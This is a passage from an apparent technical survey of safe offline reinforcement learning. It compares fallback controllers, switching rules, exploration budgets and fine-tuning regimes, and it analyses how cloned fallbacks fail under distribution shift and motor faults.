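In an ablation testing the switch on the eight robot tasks, the cloned policy alone earned the highest reward, but its cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost reduced reward a lot and still led to a higher cost than MoViL's selective intervention.

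Actual cost rises when the agent chooses the lowest predicted cost more often, probably because the minimum over ten noisy predictions tends to be an underestimate, just as the maximum in Q-learning tends to be an overestimate. The cost predictions also assume that the behaviour policy takes over after the chosen action, which does not happen in use.

### Falling back to an existing controller

A fallback can be an optimisation program instead of a learned policy. In Zhang's system for electricity networks, such a program takes over when the critics' estimates differ too much. It chooses the generator, battery and switching settings that minimise operating cost in the current period within the modelled voltage and line limits. Neural network extrapolation errors cannot affect these settings, although false sensor readings still could. Because the program optimises a single period, it may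 also leave too little battery charge for later periods.

CALF-Wrapper, a universal policy wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues, defaults to an existing controller and lets the learned policy act only under certain conditions. It uses estimated value to decide when to switch and does not measure familiarity.

The wrapper stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, which starts as the learned policy's estimated value in the first state. At each step, the learned policy may act if

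$$\hat v(s_t)\ge v^\dagger+\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the required improvement. The current value then becomes the new reference. If the value has not improved enough, the learned policy may still act with a probability that shrinks over time. In all other cases the fallback acts, and it always acts inside the goal region.

The main guarantee requires the fallback $\pi_f$ to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\text{distance to the goal}\to0\;\big|\;s_0,\pi_f\big)\ge1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state }s_0.$$

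If the value estimate also has a finite upper limit, which clipping can ensure, the wrapped policy satisfies the same condition. The estimate can rise by $\nu$ only a limited number of times, and the random permissions also stop eventually. From then on, the fallback stays in control and can reach the goal from wherever the learned policy has left the system. This holds even if the value estimates are inaccurate.

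The assumption is stronger than it looks because it must hold for every state. A controller does not qualify if there is even one state from which it can never reach the goal. If a fixed fallback satisfies the condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, it must reach the goal with probability 1, because its chance of success never drops below $1-\varepsilon$ during a run but would have to approach zero on a run that failed. A stabilising controller for a simple machine may meet this condition, but there is usually no guarantee that a policy cloned from a log does.

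The guarantee holds in the limit of infinite time and sets no deadline. In the pendulum test, $\nu$ is about 0.0155 and the upper limit on value is 0, so an initial estimate of −100 would allow up to about 6,450 improvements, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. A second theorem gives probability bounds on the time needed, but it assumes that the expected distance from the goal under the fallback shrinks at a known rate from every state. Neither theorem rules out a collision on the way.

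Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper with learned policies of different quality. The table gives average returns on the pendulum task and, in brackets, the share of 100 trials that ended at the goal. The percentages in the first column are the minimum average share of steps outside the goal region that random permission allots to the learned policy.

| Controller | Well-trained policy | Poorly trained policy |
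|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 (100%) | −373 (100%) |
| Wrapper, 0% | −215 (100%) | −372 (100%) |
| Wrapper, 10% | −203 (100%) | −376 (100%) |
| Wrapper, 50% | −220 (100%) | −675 (72%) |
| Wrapper, 95% | −306 (84%) | −1,051 (2%) |
| Learned policy alone | −341 (77%) | −1,096 (0%) |

With the well-trained policy, the wrapper outperformed both the policy alone and the fallback alone. With the poor policy, the more permissive settings often failed to reach the goal before the episode ended, even though the asymptotic guarantee still applied. Reaching the goal is also a poor indicator of return. In an underwater navigation task with a poorly trained policy, the strictest setting reached the goal every time but had an average return of −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

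*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar value test during training and gradually transfers control from an existing controller to the learned policy.

### Switching back and forth

The designs differ mainly in what they score and where the fallback comes from.

| Design | Score | Basis for the threshold | Fallback |
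|---|---|---|---|
| SEVI | Predicted risk and its uncertainty | Successful and failed rollouts | Policy trained on recovery demonstrations |
| FARL | Violations predicted over the next few steps | Chosen safety limit | Policy trained on recovery demonstrations |
| Latent safety filter | Smallest future margin, with high uncertainty treated as failure | Normal held-out trajectories for the uncertainty limit | Policy that maximises the margin |
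| MoViL | Predicted chance of staying in the safe set | Fixed at 0.99 | Lowest predicted cost among ten actions |
| Zhang's network controller | Disagreement between critics | Tolerated miss rate on known bad states | Optimisation program |
| CALF-Wrapper | Improvement in estimated value | Range of rewards near the goal | Existing controller |

All of these methods except CALF-Wrapper return control as soon as the learned policy's proposed action passes the test, which can cause rapid switching. Suppose the fallback takes over when the score reaches 0.5, each learned action raises the score by 0.1, and each fallback action lowers it by 0.1. The fallback brings the score down to 0.4, the learned policy takes it back to 0.5, and the two alternate at every step. A real machine may jerk back and forth without making progress on the task or becoming safer.

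Shithil and Liu acknowledge that SEVI can switch repeatedly near failure boundaries early in training. In their USB experiment, interventions became less frequent as the task policy improved. With a policy that no longer learns, the switching could continue indefinitely.

A common engineering remedy is hysteresis, which uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. If control returns only when the score has fallen to 0.2, the fallback in the example acts for three steps, and then the learned policy acts for three. A minimum period under the fallback has a similar effect. Both remedies delay the learned policy's return after a false alarm. CALF-Wrapper instead limits switching by requiring each new improvement to exceed the last reference value and by making the random permissions rarer over time.

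### Switching too late

An alarm can be correct and still come too late for the fallback to help. A cart travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the alarm comes 8 metres from a wall, the cart still hits it at about 4.5 metres per second. A test that checks only whether the detector flagged the trajectory would count this as a success.

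A familiarity score can trigger the fallback too late because it may stay low until the agent has already left the data. If the fallback is a cloned policy, it then has to extrapolate too. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

Looking ahead is a more direct solution, provided that the prediction accounts for what the fallback can do. FARL predicts whether the task policy will fail within $H$ steps, but not whether the recovery policy could still prevent the failure. A longer horizon allows more time to react, but the world model's errors also accumulate over more steps. MoViL estimates whether a safe continuation exists, although its ten-candidate fallback may not find it. The latent safety filter matches its switching rule to its fallback most closely, because both use the same value function. Its timing still depends on the world model, which will underestimate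 the stopping distance of a cart whose brakes have worn since the data were recorded.

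## What does the fallback cost in exploration and improvement?

If a switch always replaces unfamiliar actions, the agent never collects data on them. It can't learn whether they are good, and its uncertainty about them never falls, so the switch keeps replacing them.

Suppose the uncertainty score is one over the square root of the number of records, and the switch accepts scores up to 0.25, so an action needs at least 16 records. If the log contains 5 records of swerving at the bend, swerving scores 0.45 and the fallback brakes instead. After another 10,000 visits, the log has 10,000 more records of braking but still only 5 of swerving. If the switch let the agent swerve once in every 100 visits, collecting the missing 11 records would take about 1,100 visits.

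The operators can't see the switch's false alarms either, because they never observe what a blocked action would have done. Similarly, a bank learns whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it rejects would have. Operators do notice when the switch lets a bad action through, so experience gives them reasons to tighten it but few to loosen it.

SPIBB's copying variant still collects some data on rare actions, because it takes them as often as the behaviour policy did. An action with a probability of 0.1, for example, is recorded about once every ten visits to the state. The variant collects no data on actions that the behaviour policy never takes, so a designer who wants to learn about them has to allow some departures from logged behaviour and decide how to limit them.

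### A fixed number of departures

*Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) introduces BCOL, a method that lets the agent depart from the behaviour policy at most $B$ times per trajectory and plans where to use those departures.

The value function takes the remaining budget $b$ as an extra input, so $Q(s,b,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $b$ departures left for later steps. The update target is $r+\gamma V(s',b)$, where

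$$V(s',b)=\begin{cases}\max\Big\{\max_{a'}Q(s',b-1,a'),\;\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\beta}Q(s',b,a')\Big\}&\text{if }b>0,\\[4pt]\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\beta}Q(s',0,a')&\text{if }b=0.\end{cases}$$

The inner maximum is the value of departing from the behaviour policy at the next step, which uses one unit of the budget. The expectation is the value of following that policy and keeping the budget. With no budget, the update evaluates the behaviour policy, and with an unlimited budget it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

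Consider a task with two decisions and no discounting, in which the first choice does not affect the second.

| Decision | Reward for the usual action | Reward for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 7 |

With a budget of 1, the calculation starts at the end.

1. At the second decision, the best available reward is 7 if the agent still has its departure and 2 if it does not.
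2. Departing at the first decision is therefore worth $3+2=5$.
3. Following the usual action first and saving the departure is worth $1+7=8$, so the agent waits.

The agent earns 3 with no departures, 8 with one and 10 with two. With one departure, an agent that took the first available gain would have used it on the first decision and earned 5.

If the 7 is an overestimate and the alternative really earns nothing, the agent still saves its departure for the second decision and earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned by copying. The budget limits how many of these mistakes can occur in one trajectory, but the planner still sends the agent wherever the estimated gain is largest. In an episode of 1,000 steps, even a single departure goes to the largest estimated gain among up to 1,000 opportunities, and that estimate has a good chance of being too high.

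Liu and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to the best values achievable within the budget. The proof does not cover errors in the estimated values, and they leave the theoretical benefit of making fewer departures to future work.

At run time, the agent departs from the behaviour policy only if the learned action's value with $b-1$ departures left exceeds the usual action's value with $b$ left. Otherwise it follows that policy, or a clone if the original is unavailable. Once it has no departures left, the agent follows the clone for every remaining step, even if the last departure has taken it outside the data.

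The best version of BCOL scored a total of 1,142.0 on fifteen D4RL datasets, compared with 1,070.4 for IQL and 1,065.9 for CQL. On the six AntMaze datasets, it scored 396.0 and IQL scored 378.0. In Liu and colleagues' own table, BCOL's total on the nine locomotion datasets was 746.0, lower than the totals for two methods that learn a model of the environment, RAMBO (753.1) and ARMOR (788.6). This contradicts their claim that BCOL also beat earlier methods on those datasets. BCOL's results are averages over only three training seeds.

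They tried budgets of 1, 10 and 50 departures per episode, and chose 10 for locomotion and 50 for AntMaze. With a single departure in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, BCOL performed about as well as IQL on locomotion, where IQL's total score was 692.4 and plain cloning's was 466.7. A few well-placed departures may therefore improve performance a lot. However, the cloning scores come from an earlier paper, so part of BCOL's gain over cloning could be due to a better clone.

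Planning when to use the departures mattered, as well as limiting their number. BCOL did worse when the agent used them at random steps, even if training had taken the limit into account.

BCOL trains a policy and does not aim to collect data. It produces some records of unusual actions being used, but only actions that already have high estimates, so underestimated actions remain untested.

### Paying for exploration with earlier reward

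Conservative exploration limits how much reward the agent can lose by departing from the baseline policy, rather than how many times it departs. The agent's total reward must stay above a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have received. Wu and co-authors proposed this condition in 2016 for problems in which actions do not affect later states, and Garcelon and co-authors extended it to reinforcement learning in 2020.

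If the baseline earns $R$ per episode and the permitted loss is a fraction $\alpha$, the condition after $n$ episodes is

$$\text{total reward}\ge(1-\alpha)\,nR.$$

If the baseline earns 10 per episode, the permitted loss is 10% and the worst possible episode earns 0, each baseline episode earns 1 more than the required 9. An exploratory episode could fall 9 short, so it takes nine baseline episodes to offset one exploratory episode. Together, the ten episodes earn at least the required 90.

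More generally, if the worst exploratory episode earns $w$, the number of baseline episodes needed for each exploratory one is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)R-w}{\alpha R}.$$

Halving the permitted loss from 10% to 5% raises this number from 9 to 19. With the loss kept at 10%, raising the worst case from 0 to 5 lowers the number from 9 to 4, so a learner that can rule out the worst outcomes may explore more often. As data accumulate, the learner can replace the worst case with a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return.

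The actual result of an exploratory episode also affects how soon the next one can run. The table assumes that nine baseline episodes came first.

| Reward from the exploratory episode | Baseline episodes before the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 |

The restriction on exploration eases as evidence builds that the new policy performs as well as the baseline. A switch with a fixed uncertainty threshold does not ease in response to good performance.

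However, the condition protects only the total reward. Under the same 10% rule, an agent may earn nothing in one episode out of ten indefinitely. That may be acceptable for an online shop testing its recommendations, but in a hospital, an episode that earns nothing could mean a patient died. If the worst case is −1,000 instead of 0, the agent needs 1,009 baseline episodes before it can explore.

### Penalising only harmful departures

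A learner can also try to predict which unfamiliar actions are worth taking. *Beyond Penalization* does this with DOSER, the method that sorts actions using a diffusion model's reconstruction error.

1. DOSER adds noise to the policy's action and has a diffusion model, trained on logged actions, remove it in one step. If the restored action differs too much from the original, the action counts as OOD.
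2. A forward dynamics model predicts the state to which the action leads. A second diffusion model checks in the same way whether that state is familiar.
3. DOSER draws ten actions from its model of the behaviour policy, picks the one with the highest Q-value, and predicts its next state too.
4. The OOD action counts as beneficial if its next state is familiar and at least as valuable as the next state of the best logged-style action. Otherwise it counts as detrimental.

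Training pulls the Q-values of detrimental actions towards the lowest possible return. For a beneficial action, it uses the target

$$\eta\,\big[Q(s,a_{\text{id}})+V(s'_{\text{new}})-V(s'_{\text{id}})\big],$$

where $a_{\text{id}}$ is the best logged-style action, $s'_{\text{id}}$ is the state it leads to, $s'_{\text{new}}$ is the state the new action leads to, and $\eta=0.9$.

The unlogged right turn from B to F, which stitches two trips together, is an example. Going straight on is worth 0.9 and leads to a state worth 1, while F is worth 9. The target for the turn is $0.9\,(0.9+9-1)=8.01$, close to its true value of 8.1. But the formula omits the new action's immediate reward. If turning right also damaged the cart, for a reward of −20, its true value would be −11.9 and the target would still be 8.01.

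DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 93.0 for A2PR, the best of the twelve other methods tested. Its lead was larger on poor data. When trained on Hopper transitions from a random policy, DOSER scored 31.2 and the next best method scored 20.4.

An ablation separates the effects of detecting OOD actions and treating them selectively. These are averages over the nine datasets.

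| Treatment of OOD actions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Penalise all of them | 91.6 |
| Penalise only detrimental ones | 92.1 |
| Penalise detrimental ones and raise the value of beneficial ones | 93.2 |

Penalising every unfamiliar action therefore lowered the score by only 1.6 points on average. The largest difference was on Halfcheetah's medium-replay data, where the full method raised the score from 58.8 to 63.0. On Hopper's medium data, penalising only the detrimental actions scored lower than penalising all unfamiliar ones (99.4 against 102.1), although the full method scored 104.0. With four seeds per dataset, several of these gaps could be due to chance.

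DOSER relies on its dynamics model to predict what an unlogged action will do. The paper tests this dependence by replacing the finished model, trained for 100,000 steps, with copies saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. Scores fell on both Halfcheetah datasets tested. On the medium-replay data, a poorly trained model could make DOSER worse than the version that penalises every OOD action without sorting them.

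One possible safeguard is to train five dynamics models and reject an action when their predictions disagree. The safeguard rejected fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement. According to the paper, this suggests that the original model generalises well, although five models may be too few to detect its errors.

The OOD detector misses some altered actions. It was tested on logged actions with added noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, a quarter of the width of the action range (−1 to 1), the detector caught 58% of the altered actions. It caught 97% when the noise was twice as large, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of unaltered actions. An action that the detector misses is neither penalised nor checked for its consequences.

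DOSER's "exploration" happens entirely during offline training and produces no new data. DOSER also treats every action that leads to an unfamiliar state as detrimental, so training doesn't steer the policy toward rewards outside the logged states. The paper's performance guarantee assumes that the gap between an error-free DOSER policy and the best possible policy can become arbitrarily small. This assumption fails if the best route runs through states missing from the log.

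### Collecting data at the edge of the covered region

The agent has to visit new states to add them to the log. Confining it to familiar states prevents this, but removing the restriction brings back the risk of serious failures. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose training a policy to travel along the edge of the region the log covers, where new data are informative but the agent can still return.

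The policy learns this behaviour in a simulator and does not change after deployment. Its designers can therefore test it before release and use the data it collects in a later round of offline training.

The method needs a function $U(s)$ that measures the simulator's unreliability in each state, and a target level $U_{\text{mid}}$ that marks the edge. It adds the following reward for a step $\Delta_s=s'-s$:

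$$\tanh(U_{\text{mid}}-U)\,\langle\nabla U,\Delta_s\rangle+\big(1-|\tanh(U-U_{\text{mid}})|\big)\,\langle W\nabla U,\Delta_s\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards higher uncertainty, and the angle brackets measure how far the step goes in a given direction. In two dimensions, the matrix $W$ turns the gradient by 90 degrees, so it points along the edge. The first term draws the agent to the edge, and the second rewards it for moving along the edge in one direction.

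For a step of length 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, the extra rewards are as follows.

| Position | Step towards higher uncertainty | Step towards lower uncertainty | Step along the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty 1 below the target | 0.076 | −0.076 | 0.024 |
| At the target | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Uncertainty 1 above the target | −0.076 | 0.076 | 0.024 |

A simpler reward for being near the edge is just as high when the agent stands still there, so the agent finds one good spot and stays, which Roknilamouki and colleagues call "parking". Using only the first term does not solve the problem either. Its rewards cancel out around any closed loop and are zero along the edge itself, apart from small errors due to the step size, so the agent has no incentive to keep moving.

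The researchers tested the reward in a two-dimensional navigation task with five seeds. Without a goal, their agent circled the uncertain region, and its rate of unsafe moves stayed low. The agent with the simpler reward jittered back and forth in one small part of the edge. With a goal, their agent circled first and went to the goal near the end of the episode, while the agent with the simpler reward headed almost straight there.

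This is a favourable test because the researchers specified $U$ with a formula. A designer would usually have to estimate $U$ from the data, and the theory requires that the estimate never understate the simulator's error. Common uncertainty estimates do not guarantee this without further calibration. The test is also favourable because it is two-dimensional, so the edge of a region is a line that the agent can follow in only two directions. In more dimensions, the edge is a surface and there are many possible choices of $W$. The agent might then circle the same narrow track and miss the rest of the surface.

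A fixed policy also keeps treating the same states as uncertain after it has visited them. The first lap is probably the most informative, and later laps mostly repeat it until someone retrains the policy. The experiments measure where the agent goes, but not how much retraining on the data it collects would improve the policy.

If the system also has a run-time switch, the switch's uncertainty threshold has to be above the exploration reward's target, yet low enough that the fallback can still recover. If the target is 0.6 and the switch hands over control at 0.5, the fallback will turn the agent back before it reaches the target, and the exploration training will have been pointless.

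### When should fine-tuning let go of the offline policy?

In offline-to-online learning, the policy keeps changing as it collects data, so the designer has to decide how strongly to constrain it to what it learned offline. Constraints that are too loose can let early updates destroy a good policy, while constraints that are too tight limit how much it can improve.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fine-tuning should preserve whichever is better to begin with, the trained policy or the dataset. They measure the policy by its return and the dataset by the average return of its trajectories. They then split the best performance reached during fine-tuning into three parts:

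$$\text{best return}=\text{better starting return}-\text{largest drop below it}+\text{rise from lowest to highest return}.$$

If the better starting return is 60 and the policy falls to 40 before rising to 90, this gives $60-20+50=90$. The equation is true by definition, whereas the prediction is about which kind of fine-tuning works best.

Policy-centred methods keep the trained policy and use only new data. One collects 5,000 steps with the policy before making any updates, and the other keeps the conservative penalty from offline training. Data-centred methods draw half of each training batch from the old dataset, and one version also resets the networks to random values. The study compared the better method from each group in 63 settings (21 datasets, each with three ways of training the initial policy), with ten seeds each.

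| Better starting point | Policy-centred method won | No clear difference | Data-centred method won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8 settings) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset (23 settings) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The predictions were correct in 45 of the 63 settings. In 15 others, either the prediction or the result was a tie, but not both, and in 3 the opposite method won. Always choosing a policy-centred method would have been right in only 27 settings, so comparing starting returns is useful. When those returns were about equal, however, only 2 of 8 predictions were correct. Li and colleagues point out that the gaps between methods were below 0.1 in six of those cases, small enough for implementation details to decide the winner.

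The study also found that when the trained policy was the better starting point, collecting data before updating beat keeping the conservative penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty reduced early losses but severely limited later improvement, and it did better only when the policy was already close to optimal. When the dataset was the better starting point, resetting the networks beat keeping them in 13 of 23 settings, even though the reset discarded everything the policy had learned.

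Dropping the old data can be just as damaging. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that performed worse than its dataset, using only new data. Within the first 100,000 steps, its errors on the old data grew very large and its value estimates on that data diverged. In another example, where the policy performed better than its dataset, the errors rose much less and the estimates did not diverge.

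A designer needs the trained policy's return to use the rule, and measuring that return reliably usually means running the policy. That is easy in a simulator, but a hospital would have to treat patients with the policy to find out which regime it was in. A dataset's average return can also understate its usefulness, because a log full of failures may still show which actions to avoid. Li and colleagues treat coverage of states and actions as a secondary factor and leave it to future work.

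### A finished product or a starting point?

These methods reflect a disagreement about whether an offline policy is a finished product or a starting point for further learning. A fallback that prevents exploration harms a finished policy only through the reward lost to false alarms, but when the policy is a starting point, it also prevents the agent from collecting the data it needs to improve.

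The main argument for keeping a policy fixed after release is that engineers can test it beforehand and know that the same policy will still be running a month later. Roknilamouki and colleagues note that online updates to a neural network can change its behaviour unpredictably, and that showing these updates are reliable generally requires extensive checks before deployment.

Li and colleagues call online fine-tuning essential because policies trained only offline are often suboptimal and fail to generalise outside the data. A fixed policy also cannot adjust if roads, patients or machines change after the data are collected.

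*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats the offline policy as a prior, or first guess, that the agent revises during use. For example, a policy that receives its recent observations as input could detect that the cart is sliding more than usual and brake earlier for the rest of the trip. A fallback that takes over at the first slide may prevent the policy from getting the observations it needs to adapt.

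A policy can keep learning during use with the fallback in place. In Failure-Aware RL, the task policy kept learning while a recovery policy handled the dangerous moments, but the experiments do not show whether this protection slowed the task policy's learning.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the system will run and whether its mistakes can be undone. Suppose exploration loses 100 in reward and has a 20% chance of finding an improvement worth 1 per episode. The expected gain is 0.2 per episode, which makes up for the loss after 500 episodes. A warehouse robot may complete that many in a day, while a clinic may not see 500 similar patients in a year. The calculation also assumes that the loss stays at 100, which is reasonable for a dropped parcel but not for an injured patient.

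One compromise is to keep the policy fixed between releases. The agent collects data within tested limits, and engineers then retrain the policy, test it and release a new version. Mistakes in the policy last until the next release, but no untested update reaches a patient or a machine. Engineers also need to review the fallback's thresholds at each release, because otherwise the fallback will keep blocking actions that the new data have shown to be safe.

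## When does the fallback itself fail?

A fallback can take over at the right moment and still choose a harmful action, and then the agent has no further protection. Experiments demonstrate some causes of this failure, while the evidence for others is only theoretical.

### A clone with nothing to copy

The fallback is often a policy cloned from the same log the learned policy was trained on. If the agent is on an icy verge where no logged driver has been, neither policy has training examples of that situation, so neither can be relied on there.

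A clone that starts in familiar states may still leave them. If it makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$. The harm depends on whether the clone can correct its mistakes. The table compares the two extremes.

| Length of task | Chance of a mistake | Average steps off course, instant correction | Average steps off course, no correction |
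|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 18% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 1 | 368 |

If nothing corrects the clone's mistakes, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the time it spends off course. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the worst case follows this pattern. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and no step costs more than 1, the clone's total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon T^2$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can affect.

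A fallback may do worse than this bound suggests, because the error rate $\epsilon$ applies to the expert's states, but the fallback takes over after the agent has left them.

Cloning can also fail on short tasks. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an expert policy in a simulator of patients on heart pumps, then cloned it from 5,000 recorded runs. In the same simulator, the expert averaged 1.167 on a measure of the patients' physical condition, and the clone averaged 0.101. Each run had only six decisions, so a slow build-up of rare mistakes cannot explain the gap.

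Handing control back quickly limits the damage by keeping $T$ small. Demonstrations of recovery, like those used for SEVI, give the clone something to copy. Without new data, a designer can restrict how the clone extrapolates. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) describes existing methods that make a policy less sensitive to changes in its state, and proposes comparing how the policy responds to the same change in different states. Such restrictions help only if they suit the task, since the log has no examples of what to do on the verge.

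### When familiar states are dangerous

A fallback can fail when the logged behaviour was itself unsafe, though papers on recovery often treat "in the data" and "safe" as the same thing. If logged drivers regularly sped through a pedestrian area, a fallback that copies them will make the cart speed there too, and one that seeks familiar states may steer the cart back there.

Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, make this assumption in a method called SAS. Before acting, a pretrained transformer imagines several trajectories. SAS selects segments that stay in high-density regions and gives them to the transformer as examples to continue. The paper states that an agent stays within its safety-cost limit if it uses only state-action pairs whose density is at least

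$$\frac{d}{C_{\max}D_{\mathrm{conc}}},$$

where $d$ is the limit on total discounted cost, $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, and $D_{\mathrm{conc}}\ge1$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. Density here means the discounted number of times that the policy uses the pair.

A small example contradicts this claim. Suppose a cart can take the main road at no cost or the pedestrian area at a cost of 1 per step, and the transformer has learned from drivers who chose the pedestrian area 90% of the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted number of steps is 10, so the pedestrian area has a density of 9. A cost limit of 2 makes the threshold at most 2, so the pedestrian area passes. Yet driving like the logged drivers has a discounted cost of 9, which exceeds the limit. Han and colleagues report lower costs and fewer failures on benchmarks, so density may still be a useful guide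 when most of the log is safe.

Some methods build the assumption into the reward. CORMPO, the heart-pump method of Tumay and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for low data density and adds a bonus for high density, so the policy earns extra reward simply for staying where the log has many records.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty to IQL based on each logged state-action pair's average distance from its ten nearest neighbours. The method, Geo-IQL, exempts the 30% of pairs with the smallest distances, which are called the "Safe Core". In a hospital log, this core contains the most common treatments, whether or not they worked. The penalties fall on rare logged treatments, which may include some that saved patients. Because Geo-IQL calculates penalties only for logged pairs, it does not directly penalise treatments that are missing from the log.

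A fallback cloned from logs of mixed quality also performs poorly. On D4RL's medium-replay datasets, which include data from early in training, Wanjari reports that cloning scored 27.7 on Halfcheetah, 51.9 on Hopper and 43.2 on Walker2d. IQL scored 43.7, 80.1 and 80.2.

A designer can reduce the problem by cloning only the better trajectories, as MoViL does, or by favouring high-value states, as SCAS does. Both remedies work only if the log records the harm. If it records only delivery times, they can favour trajectories that speed through the pedestrian area.

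### When there is no way back

Most recovery methods measure how different a state is from the logged ones, which is a poor guide to whether the agent can get back. A cart in a steep ditch may be only a metre from the road but lack the power to climb out. OSR failed to rescue Walker2d after 100 random steps, which shows that recovery can become impossible for a particular policy, although a better one might have succeeded.

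Some harm remains even if the agent returns to a familiar state. If a cart's state contains only position and speed, the fallback will treat the cart's return to its lane as a full recovery, even after it has hit a pedestrian. The evidence on irreversible harm is mostly theoretical, because simulators restore the robot and its surroundings after each failure.

A constraint on the policy can also rule out the action needed to recover, as with the large step back in the line example. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) states this as a lemma, with only a proof sketch. If maintaining performance under a disturbance requires actions more than $\epsilon$ away from the behaviour policy, a method that keeps the policy within $\epsilon$ cannot generally be expected to learn them from the log.

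Suppose the logged steering actions follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cart must steer 0.3 further to the left. Shifting the distribution by 0.3 gives a KL divergence of $0.3^2/(2\times0.1^2)=4.5$. If the constraint limits the divergence to 0.5, the policy can shift by only 0.1, a third of the required shift.

The agent can avoid this problem by turning back while it still has a way out. SAS builds on the Lyapunov density model, which Kang and co-authors introduced in 2022. It gives each action the score

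$$G(s,a)=\max\Big\{-\ln\rho(s,a),\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\min_{a'}G(s',a')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\rho$ is the density. The score is high if the action is unfamiliar or if every available continuation soon becomes unfamiliar.

Suppose a cart is on a one-way ramp that leads to an area the log doesn't cover. The ramp is familiar, with $-\ln\rho=1$, while the area beyond has $-\ln\rho=9$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the score one step before the end of the ramp is $0.9\times9=8.1$, so a threshold of 5 triggers a warning even though the cart is still in a familiar state.

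But the warning weakens with distance from the end of the ramp. The score is 5.3 five steps before the end and 4.8 six steps before it. A cart entering the ramp six steps from the end therefore passes the test, and by the next step it is too late to turn back. Han and colleagues state that an agent that always minimises this score cannot leave the region below the threshold, but discounting breaks that guarantee. Their own version avoids discounting by using the lowest density along a predicted trajectory, so its warning depends on whether the model correctly predicts where the ramp leads.

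### When old actions have new effects

A fallback can repeat a logged action exactly and get a different result. For example, if a cart's brakes have worn since drivers recorded the log, the same pedal pressure takes longer to stop it. The cart's position and speed may still match states in the log, so a monitor that checks only the current state may not raise an alarm.

Ayabe and colleagues tested this with simulated motor faults. At the start of each episode, they multiplied each motor's output by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.3, or between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant, a four-legged robot. They chose the factors at random in one test and used a search algorithm in the other to find the combination that reduced the reward most.

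The offline policy was trained with TD3+BC on expert data. It was also fine-tuned online with TD3, either without faults or with worst-case faults in some episodes. These are the average normalised scores.

| Robot and test | Offline only | Fine-tuned without faults | Fine-tuned with worst-case faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no faults | 111.1 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, random faults | 62.9 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
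| Hopper, worst-case faults | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
| Halfcheetah, no faults | 96.6 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| Halfcheetah, random faults | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Halfcheetah, worst-case faults | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 |
| Ant, no faults | 119.9 | 127.7 | 130.0 |
| Ant, random faults | 86.6 | 103.4 | 99.6 |
| Ant, worst-case faults | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |

Random faults reduced the offline policy's score by 22% to 43%, and worst-case faults made the policy almost useless. Fine-tuning with faults helped greatly under worst-case faults, but on Hopper it lowered the fault-free score by 27 points.

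Earlier results from Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, suggest that narrow data is part of the problem. They trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on data from an expert or a mediocre policy. The table gives the average raw reward across the three methods.

| Robot | Data | No faults | Worst-case faults |
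|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | 2,533 | 376 |
| Hopper | Medium | 1,733 | 649 |
| Halfcheetah | Expert | 10,814 | 595 |
| Halfcheetah | Medium | 5,536 | 3,281 |
| Ant | Expert | 4,467 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Medium | 3,980 | 1,711 |

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the better worst-case results to the wider range of states and actions in the medium data. On Halfcheetah, there is another possible explanation. The policies trained on medium data earned only half as much reward without faults, and a slower gait may be easier to stabilise. On Ant, the reward without faults hardly fell, so this explanation is less likely.

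Adding faults to the logged actions while keeping the original rewards and next states did not help. With worst-case faults in the data, Hopper's average reward fell from 2,533 to 454 even in the test without faults. The policy learned from the altered records that a faulty action had the same result as the original.

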